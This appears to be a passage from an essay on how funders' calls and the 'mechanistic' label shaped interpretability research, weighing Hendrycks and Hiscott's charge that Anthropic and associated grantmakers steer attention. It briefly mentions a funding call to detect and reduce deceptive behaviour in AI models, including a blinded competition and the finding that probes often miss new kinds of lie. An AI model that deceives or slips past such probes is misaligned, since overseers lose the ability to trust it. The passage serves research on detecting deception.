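| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million across all areas | Several, including useful applications and basic understanding | Both named |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detect and reduce deceptive behaviour | Both named |

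Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights, but it also welcomed evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering. It has also described a blinded competition in which some teams must detect deceptive behaviours they have not been told about. This is a hard test for probes, which have often failed to detect new kinds of lie.

Under the 2026 call, a researcher with a good deception probe would have had a stronger application than one who had traced a circuit with no bearing on deception. In the later calls, funders judged methods mainly by what they could do, and applicants who worked on directions didn't need to call their work mechanistic. But the calls alone can't establish whether the label helped, because they show only what funders invited. One would also have to know who applied and which proposals the funders rejected.

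Individual grants also can't show whether the label affected funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to pay for interpretability research, a mentorship programme and free course materials on mechanistic interpretability. Geiger was among the researchers who applied patching to neural networks in 2020, before the mechanistic community adopted it. The grant fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, in which the word "mechanistic" attracts money and students, but Geiger's group might have received as much under another label.

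### The charge about Anthropic and grantmakers

Hendrycks and Hiscott made the sharpest accusation about funding. In the conclusion of their 2025 essay, they wrote that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record and not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They wanted the field to receive fewer resources.

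They didn't name the grantmakers or cite any grants, but there is some evidence of Anthropic's influence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability in an essay the month before. Olah, who wrote the 2021 funding call, co-founded the company. Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that Anthropic's research often sets the mechanistic community's agenda. For example, its promising results with sparse autoencoders led to a flurry of further papers.

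Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call is evidence against at least the strongest form of the charge. The call came out before the essay, invited proposals on steering, cited Hendrycks's own paper and insisted on comparisons with simpler methods. A funder that merely followed Anthropic's enthusiasm for reverse engineering would have had little reason to do this. Hendrycks also had a stake in the question, because he co-wrote the paper that launched the rival programme.

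Hendrycks and Hiscott offer a second explanation, that mechanistic interpretability attracts mathematically minded people who like neat and complete accounts. If so, many would have chosen it without encouragement from a company or a funder. Two readers replied at length beneath the essay, but they discussed its technical arguments and did not address the charge about grantmakers.

Even if Anthropic does drive attention, that would show the influence of a company and its research, not of the label. People who joined the mechanistic community got the label along with mentors, tools and a concern with AI safety that some funders shared. To isolate the label's effect, someone could send reviewers the same proposal under two titles, only one of which includes "mechanistic interpretability", and compare their ratings. Neither Saphra and Wiegreffe nor Hendrycks and Hiscott report such a test, and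 the funding calls can't substitute for one.

Researchers did well without the label in at least one case, representation engineering. Zou and colleagues had rejected the label, but research on the approach still grew quickly.
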